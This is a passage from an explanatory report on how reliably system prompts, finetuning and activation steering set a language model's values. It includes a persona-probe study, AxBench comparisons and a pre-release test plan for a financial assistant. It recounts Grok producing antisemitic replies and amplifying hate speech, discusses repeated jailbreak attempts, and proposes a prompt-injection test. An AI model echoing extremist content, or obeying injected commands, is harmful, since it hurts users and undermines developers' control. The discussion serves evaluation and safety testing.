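The personas also share only some of their internal representations. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default persona's, while the default probe's predictions of them had a correlation of 0.24. The probe is clearly more accurate than assuming the two personas agree, but it leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained.

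### A surface role or a change of state?

These results could mean that a prompt adds a role but leaves the default persona's values in place, or that it changes the model's priorities while the prompt remains in context.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the surface role. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are often easier to interpret. Gemma-3-4B answered emotional messages as itself, a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a separate condition, it wrote stories about characters.

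The four personas kept many features associated with the assistant. A feature that makes the model validate a user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of each persona's replies, and one linked to being an artificial system was active in 47 to 99 percent, depending on the persona. Most of the assistant's trait and identity features were almost absent from the stories. In later layers, the personas shared fewer features with the assistant and had more of their own.

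The contrast with stories is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the personas were replying to an upset user. A feature for validating feelings might therefore be tied to conversation in general rather than to the assistant. A persona can also keep the assistant's manner while having different priorities.

Gilg's results are better evidence for a change of state, since the direction that tracked the default persona's preferences also tracked the prompted ones. The two readings may each be right about different things. To play a greedy character well, a model needs to judge options by what the character wants, but it doesn't need false beliefs about physics. A prompt could plausibly change the model's evaluations while leaving most of its factual knowledge intact.

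The following observations, made while a power prompt is in place, would help to separate the readings.

| What researchers could examine | Expected with a surface role | Expected with a change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the trained power vector | Close to the unprompted model | Close to a model trained to value power |
| Default priorities, such as benevolence | Still active and able to affect choices | Much weaker influence on choices |
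| Removal of the obedience direction | Choices return towards the default | The preference for power largely remains |
| Choices where power is relevant but not obvious | Little change | A consistent shift towards power |

The first test needs a model finetuned to value power as a comparison. The internal reach of the prompt would then be

reach = (prompted reading − unprompted reading) / (finetuned reading − unprompted reading)

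If the reading were 1 for the original model, 3 for the prompted model and 9 for the finetuned model, the prompt would have produced a quarter of the change that finetuning did. The researchers should use tasks that don't mention power, because the prompted model might otherwise score highly just from processing the word. They would also have to check that finetuning hadn't changed the direction. After Open Character Training, the truth direction in Sturgeon's larger model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original direction.

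The tests of choice would be needed even if the score were high, because a model can represent a persona without acting on it. Blocking a route inside the model, as Ren's team did when they blocked attention to the risk sentence, could show whether the shifted representation drives the choice.

"Surface" is also a slightly misleading word because it suggests a true self underneath, when the default persona is itself a trained character. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the personas and found no clear sign of any. The surface reading is easier to defend if it means that the default persona stays partly active than if it means that the model has a hidden character that never changes.

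### Would larger models behave the same way?

All these experiments used open-weight models, because researchers need access to the activations, and most of the models were fairly small. The conclusions might not hold for the strongest commercial models.

Lampinen and colleagues found that changes in Gemma 3 depended on model size. They were large at 27 billion parameters, weaker at 12 billion and slight at 4 billion. Danilov's study mainly used the 4-billion-parameter model, so the stable assistant features reported there may partly reflect the model's small size. Danilov's team confirmed the main findings on Llama-3.1-8B, which is also small.

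Steering with the preference vector had no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, and a probe trained on the model's default persona failed to predict the preferences of a version finetuned to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models might represent several personas' preferences in the same space, while larger ones keep them more separate. Steering could also have failed because Qwen's design sends different tokens through different parts of the network.

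Developers can run such tests on their own commercial models. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose work Gilg's team cites, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affected its output. With the same kind of access, a developer could compare trained and prompted value vectors in a much stronger model than any in *Dual Mechanisms*.

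## Is prompting a reliable way to configure a model's values?

Prompting is reliable enough to set a model's tone and, with careful testing, a product's priorities, but not reliable enough to be the only protection against serious harm. The alternatives aren't generally better. In two direct comparisons on ordinary chat models, prompts had a larger immediate effect than training or activation steering.

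A reliable way to configure a model's values should produce the intended behaviour, leave other behaviour unchanged, last as long as the product needs and resist unauthorised change. Developers should also be able to check all this before users discover any failures.

No method meets all five perfectly, so the choice depends on how much failure the use can tolerate.

| Use | What matters most | Cost of a failure | Is a prompt enough? |
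|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | The intended effect in most replies | An odd-sounding reply | Usually |
| Simulated survey respondents | Realistic answers without exaggeration | Misleading research | Only after comparison with human data |
| A product's priorities | Effects on advice that last and stay confined | Poor advice for some users | Often, if the developer tests it |
| Safety limits | Resistance to people trying to break them | Serious harm | No |

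Simulated respondents can each start in a new conversation, so durability hardly matters for them.

Safety limits are different because one failure can be enough. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, GPT-5.4 followed the rule 98.3 percent of the time in McCauley's tests. That would be excellent for tone. But if someone makes n independent attempts to break such a rule, then

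P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.983ⁿ

After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 58 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may resist one kind of attack every time and an attacker can learn from failures. The calculation still shows why a high average can be not good enough for a limit that must never fail.

### Prompting and training

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) compares system prompts with finetuning as ways to induce 15 values, including honesty, creativity and privacy. It defines values as traits that a reply can express, so its list differs from Schwartz's.

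They started with four public collections of paired answers, in which a person or a model had marked the better answer. A language model listed the values each answer expressed. For each target value, the team kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and trained models to prefer that answer, even if the original rater had preferred the other. They then gave the models 6,360 writing requests about political issues and counted how often the replies expressed the value. The table shows the average percentage of replies that did so for the three fully post-trained models.

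| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In base models, prompts alone had almost no effect, and training alone raised the figure to only between 5 and 11 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors prompting. The prompt told the model to express the value explicitly, which is what the team counted. The training was also lighter than it could have been. When the researchers loosened the setting that keeps a trained model close to the original, the share of replies expressing fairness rose from 47 to 82 percent, averaged over all models with the prompt also in place. So the experiment shows that a prompt can easily beat modest training, but not that it beats training in general.

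Inducing one value also changed others. Models given the creativity treatment often expressed innovation, and those given the justice treatment often expressed fairness. Every value made the models' language more empathetic and validating, which would be unwelcome in an assistant that has to criticize people's plans. Most positive values made models refuse more harmful requests, but creativity reduced refusals, even more than deception or violence did. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

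About half the training pairs for creativity rewarded an answer that the original rater had rejected, perhaps sometimes because it was unsafe, which may partly explain the creativity result. It can't be the whole explanation, because a similar share of the empathy pairs reversed the rater's choice, yet empathy increased refusals.

These side effects are often easy to mistake for effects of training. Arora and colleagues measured them in models that had received both the training and the prompt, so the results don't show which one was responsible. Hunter's team found such side effects from both prompts and training.

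A developer can also train a prompt's effect into the weights by collecting the answers a model gives with the prompt, then training the model to give similar answers without the prompt. Arora and colleagues describe a related method, Maiya's character training, in which a model learns a persona such as "sarcastic" or "loving" from a larger model's answers and then from its own.

This would prevent the fault that affected Paul, because the software would have no persona prompt to drop. It might also make the value more resistant to argument. In Sturgeon's experiments, a model with intensive character training defended its character's beliefs much more often than a prompted one. But the training would also copy the prompt's unwanted effects. If "you greatly value security" makes an assistant prefer plain spreadsheet templates, a model trained on its answers will probably learn that preference,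 and deleting that sentence from the prompt will no longer remove it.

### Prompting and activation steering

The best-known comparison with steering is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tried to make two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. One example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), responding to the request (r) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

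score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. So a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

The team also tested most of the methods on detecting a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

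| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Learned edits to activations (LoReFT) | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Finetuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.62 | Not tested |
| One learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |

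On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, while no other method scored above 0.78. On the 2B model, the best alternatives did about as well as prompting. Prompting may benefit more from model size because larger models follow instructions better, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. With every steering method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the request.

Han and colleagues built their value vectors in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* by taking the simple difference between averages. In *AxBench*, this method steered poorly but was among the best at detection. A developer with access to the activations might therefore do better to set a value with a prompt and use the vector to monitor whether the value is still present.

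*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a newer paper, reports better results for sparse autoencoders, which came close to LoRA's score when the researchers used labelled data to help choose and label the features. That is a large improvement on 0.17, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting in *AxBench*.

*AxBench* measured short single replies and used concepts that were often about particular words. It didn't test whether an effect lasted through a conversation, held up when a user pushed against it, or changed a decision, which is where prompting is weakest. For values, its results are good evidence only about a prompt's immediate effect.

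*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025), a smaller study, measured that effect with Schwartz values by having a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. Asking for a reply that aligned with a named value raised the average score for expressing it from 0.57 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but conformity only from 0.44 to 0.54, so the average can rise substantially even when one value barely responds. The classifier that scored the replies was only moderately accurate, and its input included the previous turn as well as the reply.

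### The case for prompting

Prompting's practical advantages are at least as important as its scores.

| | Prompting | Training | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Writing and testing a few sentences | Data, computing and a separate set of weights | Access to activations, and tuning of direction and strength |
| Visibility | Anyone with the prompt can read it | Only tests reveal the effect | Only tests reveal the effect |
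| Reversal | Delete the text, and earlier replies if necessary | Return to the old weights | Switch it off |

A company can use the same model for students and pensioners by writing a different prompt for each group. If a sentence in a prompt has a bad effect, the company can remove it within minutes and rerun the same tests. Such experiments are slower and more expensive with training, and many developers rent their models through services that give them no access to the activations.

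One easily underrated advantage of prompts is that people can inspect them. A bank's compliance officer can read a system prompt, object to a sentence and see in the file's history who added it, whereas nobody can review a set of weights this way. The officer still can't tell from the wording how the model will behave, but it helps to know what the developer asked for.

Developers can also fix many prompt failures easily by rewriting a value as a rule about actions, repeating it during a long session, or telling the model where it applies. They should normally try these fixes before turning to training, which may fail in ways that are harder to see.

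### The Grok incident

The ease of changing a prompt is also a risk, and xAI's chatbot Grok is the clearest public example. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI apologised that Friday. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its explanation that an update had brought outdated code into use for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said it had removed the code and restructured the whole system.

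In a statement posted by the Grok account and reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI also named three lines in Grok's instructions that it held responsible. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had identified the lines through experiments, including ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes.

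According to the statement, these lines made Grok set aside its "core values" in some circumstances to be engaging, and made it reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The second line is an instruction to copy the tone of whatever the model is answering, so the model can follow it by copying the tone of an extremist post, even though none of the three lines is a request for hatred. This fits the evidence that prompts affect behaviour most when they imply a clear action. "Reflect that in your response" is much easier to act on than a general commitment to decency.

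Other accounts emphasise a different line of the prompt. Han and colleagues, in slides about *Dual Mechanisms*, mention an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from the prompt on the day of the incident. Several lines may have contributed, and the published statement includes no results from xAI's experiments showing how much each one mattered.

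xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is only partly convincing. A prompt can't produce a pro-Nazi character unless the model is able and willing to play one, and another model might have refused with the same instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, made a similar point to NPR, which was that such models first learn from unfiltered online text. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to run the old and new prompts on Grok and on several other models. xAI also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that blamed a few lines of text over one that blamed its main product.

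The incident shows that ordinary-looking instructions can contribute to a severe failure in a public product, and that reading them beforehand isn't enough to prevent it. One incident can't show how often prompts fail, or that a trained value would have been safer. The quick repair is evidence in favor of prompting, but NPR also reports that in May 2025 xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt when Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Two such failures in three months suggest that the company had too little control over who could change the prompt and what tests a change had to pass.

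### What developers do now

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers set priorities through prompts, but neither lets developers decide its most important limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's rules for model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work.

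Most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that developers and users can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hints in the context can override a default about style, but only an explicit instruction can override a default such as objectivity. Developers and users cannot override hard rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risks and breaking the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this order of authority essentially unchanged in the October version. A developer can therefore tell a financial assistant to be cautious or bold, but cannot authorize it to help with fraud.

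The hard rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI had explained in March that training can lag behind a revision, teach something inconsistent with it, miss rare situations, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. OpenAI publishes test scenarios to measure the gap, and describes monitoring and policy enforcement as further protection.

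Anthropic's most general document is its constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the document covers how Claude should weigh helpfulness to Anthropic, to operators who build on its models, and to users. It also describes more specific guidelines, on matters such as medical advice, that should never conflict with the constitution. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes the constitution ranks priorities and includes hard constraints.

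Anthropic uses system prompts for things that are more likely to change. *System prompts* explains that the prompt for Anthropic's own apps gives Claude current information and encourages behaviour such as objective discussion. Updates to this prompt don't apply to the service outside developers use, so a developer who likes how Claude behaves in the app can't assume a product built on the same model will behave the same way.

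These prompts change often. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* lists new guidance from April 2026 to be more concise and to act sooner instead of asking clarifying questions. Anthropic publishes old and new versions for its consumer apps, but not for Claude Code or Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). According to Lawfare, other labs keep theirs private.

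This division of labour is sensible, but it isn't independent evidence that training enforces limits reliably. The companies may train limits into their models partly because outside developers write their own prompts and could leave the limits out.

### An acceptance test for a cautious financial assistant

A developer can find out whether a particular prompt is good enough by testing it before release. Suppose the household-budget assistant grows into a financial assistant that also recommends investments, and its system prompt now includes:

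*Prioritise caution. Recommend investing only money that the user won't need within five years, and state the main risk of any plan.*

The developer should first record the model version, settings, test cases and scoring method, much as Abbo and Belpaeme's procedure requires. The baseline is the same assistant without these two sentences.

The main test should use behaviour. The developer could invent 200 users with different savings, debts and plans, and have each ask what to do with some spare money without mentioning caution. Suppose the assistant recommends investing money the user will soon need in 40 percent of cases without the prompt and 20 percent with it. If the two sets of answers are independent, then

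standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The improvement is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 29. With only 20 users, the interval would run from −8 to 48, and the developer couldn't be confident that the prompt helped.

Han and colleagues warn that prompted values can be exaggerated, so some of the invented users should have secure jobs, large savings and thirty years until retirement. An assistant that tells these users to keep all their money in cash has become a worse adviser.

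To look for spillover, the developer can replace "caution" with "growth" and compare choices that neither word should affect, such as which of two equally good spreadsheet templates to use. The developer should also check that the quality of the assistant's other work hasn't dropped.

To test whether the prompt still has an effect late in a conversation, the developer can copy a conversation after forty ordinary requests, ask each copy for investment advice, and make the same comparison with the unprompted assistant at that point. If the effect has faded, inserting one exchange as a reminder may restore it, just as one inserted exchange restored the default style in long coding sessions. The developer would then need to test the version with the reminder.

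The developer's tests of conflicting requests should include empty objections, new facts that justify different advice, and users who knowingly accept a risk. As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI's general position is that the model should warn people who knowingly make a bad choice but let them make it. A developer who wants the model to be firmer should say so explicitly and test it, since models differ in how well they rank a developer's instructions above a user's. The tests should also include a web page containing a command to ignore the assistant's instructions.

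Paul's persona disappeared when a session resumed, so after resuming a session, the developer should inspect the text that the software actually sends to the model. The developer should then test the assistant by asking it for advice on a new case.

| Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Advice to users who will soon need the money | At least 15 points fewer unsuitable recommendations than without the prompt |
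| Advice to users who can afford risk | At most 5 points more recommendations to hold only cash |
| Unrelated choices | Less than 5 points' difference between "caution" and "growth" |
| Turn 40 | At least 80 percent of the effect at turn 1 |
| Conflicting requests | The intended response in 95 percent of cases |
| Resumed sessions | The prompt in every request, and the same effect as in a new session |

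These pass marks are only examples, and an app that teaches investing with pretend money could accept much looser ones.

The developer should repeat every test after any change to the model, the prompt or the software. A new model can have a different default persona, which changes both the baseline and the effect of the prompt. The October Model Spec, for instance, removed sections that instructed the model to be curious and to love humanity. The repeated tests should include some new cases, because a developer who has revised a prompt until it passes the old cases may have fitted it only to those.

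If the assistant passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A rule that the assistant must never move a user's emergency savings therefore belongs in the payment software, which can block the transfer regardless of the model's output.
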